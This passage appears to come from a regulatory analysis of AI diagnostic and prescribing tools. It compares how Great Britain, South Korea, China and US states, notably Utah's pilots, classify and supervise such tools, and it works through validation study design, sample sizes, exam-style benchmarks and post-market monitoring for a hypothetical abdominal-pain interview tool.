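The draft would also let makers agree a plan for future software changes with an approved body and then make those changes without full recertification. This could help with foundation models, which change often. NHS England drew up such a plan in the Airlock for a tool that writes discharge summaries. A new foundation model could count as a major or a minor change, depending partly on whether it belonged to the same family as the old one. Makers of Class I software could not use these plans because they have no approved body to agree them with.

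From 2028, makers could also rely on authorisation from the United States, Canada or Australia. The MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists 510(k) clearance, De Novo classification and premarket approval as acceptable for software in Class IIa and above. An approved body would still check that differences between the countries do not make the software less safe or effective. For an interview tool, these might include differences in how patients describe pain or how quickly they can see a doctor. A successful De Novo request for Version A would therefore also help its maker enter the UK market.

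### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. The Commission published its recommendations a year later, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. The recommendations are advisory, and the Commission expects a separate response from across government (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026).

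The Commission's main proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and get fuller authorisation once it had performed safely with real patients. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, a way for the public to look up safety problems with a particular device, and stronger enforcement powers.

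Staged authorisation would suit Version A fairly well. The tool could start in a few clinics where a nurse reads each report before the patient does, with that check removed only if the results were good. However, the early stage would test something closer to Version B, so it would show how often the reports are wrong but not what patients do when they read a wrong one on their own.

On classification, the Commission disagrees with the direction of the draft regulations. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's finding that makers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, which leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood. The Commission thinks some of these products need more oversight before use. It recommends a clearer definition of a device and a classification system that addresses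 the known weaknesses of self-declaration. If the government accepts this, it will have to revise software rules that the MHRA drafted only four months earlier. A maker planning for Class I in Great Britain may therefore find that the classification does not last.

### South Korea

South Korea has a separate statute for digital health products, the Digital Medical Products Act, which took effect on January 24, 2025. It covers software that uses AI or other digital technology to diagnose or treat disease, among other purposes. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, the national regulator, classifies devices by their purpose and the harm they could cause, from Class 1 to Class 4, the highest.

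Version A is a digital medical device under this definition because its purpose is to diagnose. It seems more likely to be Class 3 than Class 2, since the patient acts on the report without a professional and a missed appendicitis can cause serious harm. The Act also has a category for health support products that are not medical devices, such as those that track daily habits. A food diary might fit this category, but the abdominal pain tool would not.

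In January 2025 the ministry also issued a guideline on the approval and review of generative AI medical devices, well before the FDA's discussion paper on the same subject. Makers must support an application with evidence of safety and performance, and a device with no approved equivalent generally needs clinical trial data. Version A's maker would probably need to run a trial, because comparing the tool with an older product would be as difficult as in the United States.

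Korean companies have applied generative models to radiology. Deepnoid's M4CXR, for example, drafts reports from chest X-rays. Approval of such a product would be a limited precedent for Version A, because the software starts from a standard image and a radiologist reads the draft.

### China

The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), China's device regulator, issued a classification guideline for AI medical software in July 2021. It classifies software as a medical device if the software's core function is to process or analyse "medical device data" (objective data such as scans and heart tracings) for a medical purpose. The guideline excludes software that works on other information, such as patients' own complaints and the written conclusions of test reports.

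On that wording, Version A is not a medical device in China, even though it names a likely illness, because the man types only his complaints. Typing in the conclusion of an ultrasound report would not change the classification, but uploading the ultrasound image for the tool to analyse would make it a device. This is nearly the reverse of the approach in Europe, where classification depends on the tool's purpose regardless of the source of its data. The Chinese guideline also excludes a product that could do a lot of harm. It is older than the current generation of medical chatbots, so the maker should ask the NMPA for a formal classification before relying on the exclusion.

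The class of device software depends on what it does with the data and how well established its algorithm is. If the algorithm is new or not yet well proven to be safe and effective, software that assists decisions is in Class III, the highest class. Assisting decisions includes identifying lesions, judging what they are and suggesting treatment. Software that only processes or measures data to give clinicians reference information is in Class II. A version of the tool that read scans and suggested appendicitis would therefore be in Class III, while one that only measured the width of the appendix would be in Class II.

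Even if Version A fell outside device law, the maker could not offer it as an online medical consultation in China. China licenses internet hospitals to treat patients remotely, and the health authorities' 2022 rules for them forbid AI software to stand in for the doctor. The rules also require the doctor to write prescriptions personally and ban prescriptions that AI generates automatically. Rules from 2018 limit online treatment to follow-up care for common and chronic diseases. The man has new pain that no doctor has seen, so even a human physician at an internet hospital could not diagnose him online and would have to send him to a clinic.

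The table compares Version A in the three countries, using typed text only.

| | Great Britain | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Rule 10 of the old EU directive, through the 2002 regulations | Digital Medical Products Act | NMPA's 2021 classification guideline |
| Medical device? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Likely class | IIa | 3, possibly 2 | None; III if it analyses scans to suggest a diagnosis |
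| Review before sale | Approved body, or an EU certificate for now | Regulatory review, probably with a clinical trial | None under device law |
| Main uncertainty | Draft regulations and the response to the Commission | The class and the size of the trial | Whether the NMPA would apply the exclusion to a diagnostic chatbot |

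## Licensing law and AI that diagnoses without a clinician

If the FDA authorises Version A, its maker can sell it throughout the United States, but each state still decides who may practise medicine there. California, for example, makes it a crime to diagnose an ailment without a medical licence or other legal authority. The FDA has cleared the insulin app UpDoc, but McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* predicts that clinical AI will probably remain a support tool for clinicians, partly because of state laws like California's.

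Version A tells the man that he probably has a stomach bug, without any licensed person being involved. A neighbour who did the same for money would be practising medicine without a licence. A state could treat the company as an unlicensed practitioner too, because Version A takes a history and applies medical knowledge to one patient, which is most of what a doctor does on the phone. The company could reply that licensing laws are about people and that Version A is a product, like a home pregnancy test or a medical encyclopaedia. However, a pregnancy test only measures one hormone, and an encyclopaedia gives every reader the same information. It is uncertain whether a court would accept the state's view. According to slides from the State of Utah, the law has a gap because it has no regulatory category for systems that behave like supervised practitioners.

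Version B mostly avoids the licensing problem because a physician examines the man and makes the diagnosis under his own licence. Version C gives no diagnosis, so the problem does not arise.

### How Utah relaxes its rules for a pilot

Utah was the first state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. Its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it power to make regulatory mitigation agreements. Under the Utah Code, these agreements let a company use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it.

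The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the procedure. A company describes its product and the rule that blocks it. Outside clinicians and a working group of the Medical Licensing Board review the proposal, and the company usually revises it several times. The head of the agency that regulates the activity must then sign the agreement. The agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two 12-month extensions, and the office can end it at any time.

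Utah does not license the software. A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, including those no physician has looked at, and the company must carry malpractice insurance for AI or insure itself. In effect, the state still makes a physician responsible but has relaxed the expectation that the physician decides each case.

### Prescription renewals by Doctronic

The first prescribing pilot, by the company Doctronic, started in January 2026. For $4, its AI checks a patient's medication, side effects, allergies and drug interactions, then decides whether to recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The pilot covers almost 200 drugs, including antidepressants and anticlotting agents (Aaron and Robertson, 2026, *The First AI Drug Prescriber*).

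In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review them soon afterwards. In the third, they check a random sample. The agreement originally allowed the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medications. It has also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

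On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reports the board's argument that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. That is a good answer about the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would happen when physicians stopped approving every renewal. Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in May, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

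In the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

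If the software had been acting alone, about 9 in every 100 renewals it recommended would have gone out against the reviewing physician's judgment, though the physician may have been wrong in some of those cases. In a separate pilot for psychiatric prescriptions, the company Legion Health must meet a much higher standard of more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

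The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early update on Doctronic, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, records no serious safety incidents after about three months. The company rated the AI's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In November 2026, ten months into the pilot, a practitioner was still authorising every request, so there was no evidence from the pilot about what happens when the AI prescribes alone.

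### The Nolla acne pilot

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, is closer to Version A because the software assesses a new complaint. Adult patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their medical history. The app then calculates a severity score and chooses from a short list of creams and gels (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It must turn away patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding or who have severe acne.

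*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state's own description is stricter in some ways. The state says two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, and the company can move on only after at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions across hundreds of cases. Later audits are monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions. The safety protocol attached to the signed agreement binds the company, so that is the place to check these details.

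Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The company gave this figure before the pilot had produced any results.

The chance of seeing at least one error in a stage with *n* cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the error rate, if errors are independent and the reviewer recognises every one. The table uses Bruce's patient numbers and assumes one prescription per patient. It also assumes a weekly sample of 25, since the real size will depend on how many people use the app.

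| Stage | Cases reviewed | Chance of seeing an error if 1 in 100 is wrong | Chance if 1 in 1,000 is wrong | Highest error rate that zero errors leaves plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 98% | 33% | 0.7% |
| One weekly sample | 25 | 22% | 2.5% | 11% |

The first stage can therefore expose a tool that is often wrong, but it provides little evidence about rare errors. A reviewer who catches only half the errors lowers the first figure in the table from 63% to 39%. The weekly samples add up over time and are useful for noticing a sudden drop in quality after a software update, but they are a poor way to find a mistake that affects one patient in a thousand. In the second and third stages, the patient may also already have the wrong cream by the time anyone notices the error.

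That is probably tolerable for acne, but the same design would be much less safe for abdominal pain. In the invented group of 1,000 adults, the tool missed 5 cases of appendicitis, so a first stage with 100 patients would have only a 39% chance of including even one miss. The 95% agreement threshold would not help much either, because a tool that never suspected appendicitis would still be right about it in 950 of the 1,000 cases, or exactly 95%. Reviewers would have to follow up the patients and count missed appendicitis separately.

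Version A could not currently enter the programme anyway, because Utah excludes emergency and acute care from its pilots. The office says it wants more evidence where a wrong answer does more harm and is harder to undo.

### Licensing a function or licensing a provider

On November 24, 2026, Utah's AI office published draft legislation for the 2027 session that would make some of this practice permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of system. An assistive system suggests a diagnosis but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows a protocol that the clinic has agreed to in writing, and can act before any provider looks at the case. An "integrated autonomous system" diagnoses or treats someone without a clinician properly checking its output. Version A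 fits that description. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a mitigation agreement.

Under the draft, Version B is assistive only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. Checking a sample does not count, nor does releasing the output unless the clinician stops it, nor does review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time. The state could therefore treat Version B as an autonomous system if a clinic gave its physician 30 seconds to review each output, even if the software had not changed.

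It also works better for licensing than a scale based only on the actions the software executes. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy, divided mainly by whether a person authorises each action before the software executes it. That suits an AI that orders drugs, but Version A executes nothing, so it could rank as mere advice even though it makes a diagnosis that no clinician has seen.

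The Cicero Institute, a policy group, wants states to go further and license the company itself as a health care provider. Under its model bill, a company would get a two-year provisional licence, then a full one if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa this year.

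The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) compares AI's path to acceptance with that of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also gained acceptance through supervised practice. It would require a supermajority for rules that restrict what AI may do, to stop doctors from protecting their own trade. The worry about self-interest is reasonable. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina dental board, run largely by practising dentists, that had tried to drive cheaper teeth-whitening services out of business. The automatic licence is much harder to defend, because it would let an untested tool reach patients if the agency was slow or underfunded.

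The American Medical Association also uses "licensure" for AI, but only to mean permission for a system to work in a defined clinical role, not to practise medicine. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect already given "something that is not human a medical license". That is legally wrong because a physician's name is still on each prescription, but it is a reasonable description of how the later phases work in practice, when that physician may never see the case.

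### State disclosure and title laws

Some states have passed narrower laws that apply whether or not the AI is practising medicine. These three have quite different triggers.

| Law | Who must comply | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, from January 2025 | Health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices | They use generative AI to produce a communication about a patient's clinical information | They must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human; exempt if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it |
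| California AB 489, from January 2026 | Developers and deployers of AI | The product or its advertising uses a title or phrase implying that it has a health care licence, or that a licensed person is giving the advice | Prohibited; licensing boards can enforce it |
| Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, from August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy, including licensed therapists | AI provides therapy, makes therapeutic decisions or communicates therapeutically with clients | Prohibited; a therapist must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan |

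AB 3030 does not cover a software company that sells Version A directly to patients, although the notice seems most needed there. A clinic that offered Version A would have to show the notice throughout the chat. Clinics using Versions B and C probably need it too, because a physician reads the report but nobody reads the tool's questions about the patient's health before the patient sees them.

AB 489 applies to the software company. It would bar the company from presenting Version A as "your AI doctor", but it would not stop Version A from naming appendicitis as a diagnosis. The Illinois law would apply only if the company added something like a programme of cognitive behavioural therapy.

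Utah's 2024 AI law required physicians and other regulated professionals to disclose their use of generative AI prominently and in advance, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals*. The state amended the law in 2025, so a clinic should check the current wording.

According to Tanner, Manatt Health counted more than 280 health AI bills in state legislatures in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states.

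Federal politicians have tried to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so makers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. As Hooper Lundy describes, Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations, so it would not exempt them from state laws.

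### Who may judge a machine's competence

The FDA's idea of assessing AI devices in somewhat the same way states assess doctors has made the boundary between federal and state law more important. Law360 reports that some legal experts also see potential for confusion among regulators.

The case for FDA regulation starts with the definition of a device, which covers products intended for diagnosis and has no exception for those that do a doctor's work. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Its accuracy was a property of the product that the FDA could measure, and so is how often Version A misses appendicitis. A second, practical argument is that fifty medical boards could hardly each test a model that changes several times a year, and most have little experience of testing software.

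On the other side, states have licensed doctors since the nineteenth century, and they judge competence by more than a score. A medical board can question doctors about their decisions and suspend them for bad ones. The federal device statute also states that it does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or use a legally marketed device for a patient. Lawyers often cite this provision to show that Congress left medical practice alone. It offers less support than it appears to for Version A, because there is no practitioner whose authority needs protecting.

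The states have a better argument under the rules on conflicts between federal and state law. The device statute blocks state requirements about a device's safety or effectiveness that differ from federal ones, but under FDA regulations it does not displace state licensing of medical practice. Authorisation of Version A would therefore not give its maker a right to diagnose people in Utah. But Version A's only function is to diagnose, so a Utah ban would regulate both a device, as the maker would argue, and the practice of medicine, as the state would argue.

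The most defensible division is for the FDA to judge how well the tool performs and for states to decide which conditions it may handle and who must supervise it. Under that division, the FDA can borrow methods from medical examinations without exceeding its powers, as long as nobody treats a pass as a licence. Congress could settle the matter itself. According to Nonalgorithmic, Senator Bill Cassidy's draft bill would instead have Medicare try out payments for AI that does clinical work independently, which would give states a financial reason to allow it.

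Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that state programmes can waive state requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot began. Under the FDA's reading of the exemption for clinical decision support, the app appears to be a device, because it analyses photographs and gives its output to patients. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

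## Planning the clinical validation and the monitoring after release

Whether the maker of Version A applies to the FDA, a notified body or South Korea's ministry, it has to show through clinical validation that the tool gives accurate and useful reports to the people who will use it. The maker should settle the validation plan before it sees any results, because it could make almost any tool look good by choosing the patients, the definition of appendicitis and the pass mark afterwards.

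The EU's guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software, MDCG 2020-1, divides the evidence into three parts. The FDA adopted nearly the same division in 2017 from a document by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum.

| EU term | US term | What it means for Version A | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Valid clinical association | The symptoms it asks about really are related to appendicitis | Textbooks, guidelines, published studies |
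| Technical performance | Analytical validation | The software turns a given set of answers into the right output, reliably | Test cases, repeated runs, reworded answers |
| Clinical performance | Clinical validation | Its reports are right for real patients in the intended setting | A study with patients |

The first part is easy for pain that moves from the navel to the lower right, which doctors have linked to appendicitis for over a century. It is harder for the other cues a language model might react to, such as a patient's spelling. The maker can't list all of those cues, so the evidence has to rely more on the other two parts. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on the other. For example, it may give the textbook diagnosis for every complete set of answers and still do badly with patients who forget to mention vomiting.

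### Patients, reference diagnosis, comparator and endpoints

The plan first has to define the intended patients, who for Version A are adults at home with new abdominal pain. Recruiting in an emergency department would be quicker, but people there have already decided they need urgent care. More of them have appendicitis, often at a later stage with clearer symptoms, so the tool would probably look more sensitive than it is at home. The plan also has to define the users, including the languages they write in and how well they read. In Version B, the physician is a user too.

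Next, the researchers need a reference diagnosis, the best available answer to what was wrong with each patient. If a patient has surgery, a pathologist can examine the appendix. The researchers can't operate on the other patients just to check, so they need scans for some of them and a follow-up call after perhaps 30 days for everyone. The follow-up is essential because if a tool flags 45 of 50 people with appendicitis and the researchers investigate only the people it flagged, they will miss the other 5, and the sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Whoever decides on the reference diagnosis should not see the tool's report, since it could influence them.

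A comparator shows whether the tool's performance is good enough. The FDA suggested several in an August 2026 discussion paper, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A maker could compare its device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". If a clinician works with the device, the comparison could involve the two as a team.

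Comparing Version A with a median clinician who reads only the man's typed answers gives both the same information, but it favours the software, because in a clinic the same doctor would also press on his belly. A good plan would include this comparison and a second one with what he would otherwise have done that evening, such as calling a nurse line, asking a general chatbot or going to bed, which is closer to the choice he actually faces.

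The main endpoint for Version A should be whether it tells the right people to get care the same day, which matters more than whether it names the disease. If the report suggests a kidney infection and sends the man to hospital, the doctors there can find the appendicitis, but a report that names appendicitis and advises waiting until Monday could seriously harm him. Secondary endpoints could include how often the report contradicts the interview, how often repeated interviews lead to different advice, and how many interviews end without a report.

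For Version B, the accuracy of the physician's decisions with and without the draft matters more than the accuracy of the draft itself. For Version C, the researchers would count the facts that the summary omits or changes, and ask independent physicians which of these errors could have affected the patient's care.

### How many patients the study needs

In the earlier example, 1,000 people use a tool with 90% sensitivity, and 5% of them have appendicitis. If the tool's specificity rose from 80% to 85%, it would still flag 45 people with appendicitis and miss 5, but false alarms would fall from 190 to about 142. The share of flagged people who have appendicitis would therefore rise from 19% to 24%.

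The 5 missed cases are among the about 812 people whom the tool clears, so their chance of appendicitis drops from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 160. Whether that is low enough to tell someone to stay at home is a medical judgement that the maker has to justify.

The sample size depends mainly on how precisely the maker wants to know the sensitivity. With the usual approximation, the number of people with appendicitis needed for a 95% confidence interval is

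*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *d*²

where *s* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 139 people. Since only 1 user in 20 has appendicitis, the researchers need about 2,780 patients to find them. Chance could still leave them short, and recruiting about 3,100 would give them a 90% chance of getting at least 139 cases.

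A study large enough to give a narrow margin can still be too small to show that sensitivity passes a threshold. If the tool catches 125 of the 139, the confidence interval runs from about 84% to 94%, so the maker has not shown a sensitivity above 85%. The table gives the numbers for different aims, assuming a true sensitivity of 90%. Its last column is for a disease that affects 1 user in 1,000.

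| Aim | Cases needed | Patients if 5% have the disease | Patients if 0.1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate sensitivity to within 5 points | 139 | 2,780 | 139,000 |
| Estimate it to within 2 points | 865 | 17,300 | 865,000 |
| Show that it exceeds 85%, with an 80% chance of success | 363 | 7,260 | 363,000 |

A company is unlikely to recruit 139,000 people to test the tool on leaking aortic aneurysms, yet this is the sort of disease that makes Version A dangerous. A smaller study can easily give false reassurance. Even if it included 30 people with an aneurysm and the tool flagged all of them, the true miss rate could still plausibly be almost 10%.

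The maker has to combine weaker kinds of evidence instead. It could have actors play patients whose cases come from real hospital records. It could recruit people soon after a confirmed diagnosis, although these people already know their diagnosis and the sickest cannot take part. It could also add a fixed rule that sends anyone over 60 with sudden severe pain and fainting to emergency care. Engineers can test that rule thoroughly, but it causes more false alarms. None of these steps measures the tool's sensitivity for aneurysms among people at home, and the maker should state that plainly in its application and in the instructions for users.

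The same problem arises within subgroups. If a fifth of the 139 people with appendicitis are over 65, the sensitivity estimate for that age group is based on only 28 people and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Older patients often have less typical symptoms, so the tool might well do worse in this group. The maker should decide in advance which subgroups matter most and recruit extra people for them, because recruiting enough for every combination of age, sex, language and education would be too expensive.

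Finally, the plan needs tests of how people use the tool. The FDA's guidance on human factors suggests at least 15 people from each group of users for a usability study, which is enough to find a confusing button but too few to measure how often a rare mistake happens. So the main study should also record whether patients followed the advice. Suppose the tool correctly flags 45 of 50 people with appendicitis, a sensitivity of 90%. If 9 of those 45 stay at home anyway, only 36 of the 50, or 72%, get care because of the tool.

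### The trial behind IDx-DR

The best precedent for a study of Version A is the trial of IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the autonomous eye software that the FDA authorised in 2018 through the De Novo route. The software examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that developed the software, and his colleagues published the trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018.

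The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites in the United States. The company locked the software before the trial began. Staff without experience of retinal photography took the pictures after about four hours of training, as they would in ordinary use. For the reference diagnosis, trained photographers took wider images and a scan of the retina's layers, and an independent reading centre graded them without knowing the software's result.

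The researchers had set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the software reached 87.2% and 90.7%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure may be slightly under the threshold. Of the 852 participants with a reference diagnosis, 819 (96%) got a usable result from the software, and 198 of those had the disease. To find enough cases, the researchers had recruited some participants because their blood sugar was poorly controlled, and they corrected the main figures for this.

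Much of this also applies to a tool that interviews patients. Version A's maker can lock the software, set thresholds in advance, test the tool with ordinary users in the intended setting, and compare its results with a better reference than a second opinion based on the same information. The maker should also report the cases in which the tool gives no result. For example, if 10 of 139 people with appendicitis abandon the interview because they are in too much pain, and the tool flags 125 of the other 129, leaving out the 10 would raise the reported sensitivity from 90% to 97%, although they may be the people who most needed help.

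Other parts of the IDx-DR study do not carry over. IDx-DR checks for one disease, while Version A has to deal with dozens. About a quarter of the participants with usable results had retinopathy. At that rate, about 575 of Version A's users would be enough to find 139 cases of appendicitis, but appendicitis is less common, so the study would need more users. A company can also test a new version of image-reading software on old photographs and compare the results. Old interviews are less useful for this, because a new version of an interview tool may ask questions that the earlier patients never answered.

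### Benchmarks modelled on medical exams

The competency-based approach in the FDA's discussion paper starts with benchmarking, which means running many tests without patients. According to Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the maker would run these tests on the finished product, as patients or clinicians will use it, not on the foundation model alone.

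The paper proposes ten elements, which Innolitics lists in full. A maker would choose those that fit its product's purpose and risk. The table gives an invented example of a test for each element, using Version A.

| Element | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | The patient first mentions fainting in his sixth answer |
| Staying within its purpose | The user claims to be a doctor and asks for antibiotics |
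| Admitting uncertainty | The answers fit a stomach bug and appendicitis equally well |
| Clinical knowledge | The patient takes steroids, which can hide signs of infection |
| Gathering information | The tool has to ask whether the pain has moved |
| Handling numbers | The patient gives his temperature as 101 without a unit |
| Communication | People with limited reading skills explain the report in their own words |
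| Robustness | The same case comes up 20 times in different wording |
| Performance in subgroups | The same case comes up in several dialects |
| Acting on its own | Not needed, unless the tool can book visits or order drugs |

Refusing too often also counts as a failure, because a tool that answers every question with "see a doctor" would avoid many errors but be useless.

The maker would set its methods and pass marks in advance. Independent experts would score the answers, and the FDA is open to a language model doing some of this scoring if it is also independent. Innolitics has advocated automated scoring since 2024 and suggests having people score 1,000 reports to prepare a model that scores the rest. This would save a lot of money, but the scoring model could miss the same things as the device, especially if both were trained on similar data. People should therefore also check a random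 sample of the cases that the scoring model passed.

Another weakness of public benchmarks, which the FDA acknowledges, is that a foundation model's training data may have included the questions and answers, so a high score may reflect only memorisation. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering whether independent organisations could keep the test data and run parts of the assessment. That would help keep the data secret, and a common exam would also let reviewers compare products. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a more ambitious proposal for a public-private national board that could certify clinical tools and withdraw certification.

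### Clinical confirmation

Even a good exam doesn't establish how the tool performs with real patients, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. The paper lists five methods, roughly ordered by rigour and by how much they expose patients to the device. It says a prospective study "might not" be necessary in every case.

| Method | How it could work for the abdominal pain tool | Main weakness |
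|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The tool reads answers that past patients gave to a nurse | It cannot ask its own questions |
| Shadow deployment | The tool runs during real care, but nobody acts on its output | A silent tool has no conversation |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play set cases | Actors give clearer and more consistent answers than sick people |
| Clinician adjudication | Independent physicians judge real interviews and reports | They may agree with each other and be wrong about the illness |
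| Prospective study | Patients use the tool, and researchers follow them up | It is slow and expensive, and rare diseases hardly appear |

*Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device* (Giese, 2026) argues that the first two methods won't work for interactive devices, because each reply affects what the user says next. Giese is a partner at Innolitics, which sells help with such studies, but the argument is correct for whole conversations.

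Still, this doesn't seem to be a good enough reason to drop both methods. Researchers can give the tool a finished transcript and check whether it draws the right conclusion, which cheaply tests its diagnosis, though not its interviewing. They could also change the shadow method so that patients who already have an appointment do the interview in the waiting room, while the software withholds its report from them and from the physician. The conversation would be real, and no one would act on the diagnosis. Someone would have to watch for emergencies, and the questions might still worry or reassure people, but this would be a good stage before a study in which patients read the reports.

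The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it may suggest that a device has a general, human-like ability. It wants the FDA to assess defined tasks, such as gathering information and recognising urgent cases, and to give examples of when shadow deployment is enough. The FDA's ten elements are already fairly close to a list of tasks. But the warning is fair for advertising, since a company whose product passed would be tempted to call it "board certified", and patients would take that to mean much more than the test had shown.

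Lenz considers the methods reasonable but points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation. The new terms may confuse companies that have to fit them into existing quality systems. Her more serious criticism is that the paper does not explain how to write the design requirements from which a maker derives its pass marks. For example, a benchmark score of 90% means little until someone has decided which errors Version A must never make and which it may make occasionally.

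Sample size is also unresolved. The FDA concedes that some of these studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints" and asks for advice. Accepting such a study for Version A would be a large concession. A study of 300 users would include about 15 people with appendicitis. If the tool caught 14 of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. Good benchmark results make the lower end of that range less likely only if the test cases resemble what patients type.

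### What monitoring can detect

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the product more closely afterwards. Innolitics calls this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the software and one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company with no revenue yet. Lenz is more sceptical that the FDA will do this. Earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data.

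Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three kinds of monitoring in the paper. The maker could repeat its benchmarks against the original thresholds, have clinicians review samples of real interviews and reports, and look for drift, a gradual loss of performance as patients, data or parts of the software change. A new group of users can cause drift even if the code stays the same. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* also lists changes in clinical practice and in how people use a system as possible causes.

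Clinicians who review transcripts can spot that the tool did not ask where the pain was, or that the report contradicts the patient, but they usually cannot tell when a plausible report is wrong. If the tool misses a man's appendicitis and his appendix bursts, the hospital that treats him will have a record of it, but the maker will find out only if he complains or someone follows him up.

Even perfect follow-up detects problems slowly. Suppose Version A has 1,000 users a month, including 50 with appendicitis, and an update cuts its sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The expected number of missed cases rises from 5 to 10 a month. If the maker investigates whenever it finds 10 or more misses in a month, about 2% of normal months will trigger a false alert, and the maker will have only a 56% chance of noticing the problem in the first month after the update. Counting the users the tool flags would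 not help, because the expected total would fall only from about 187 to 182, well within normal variation.

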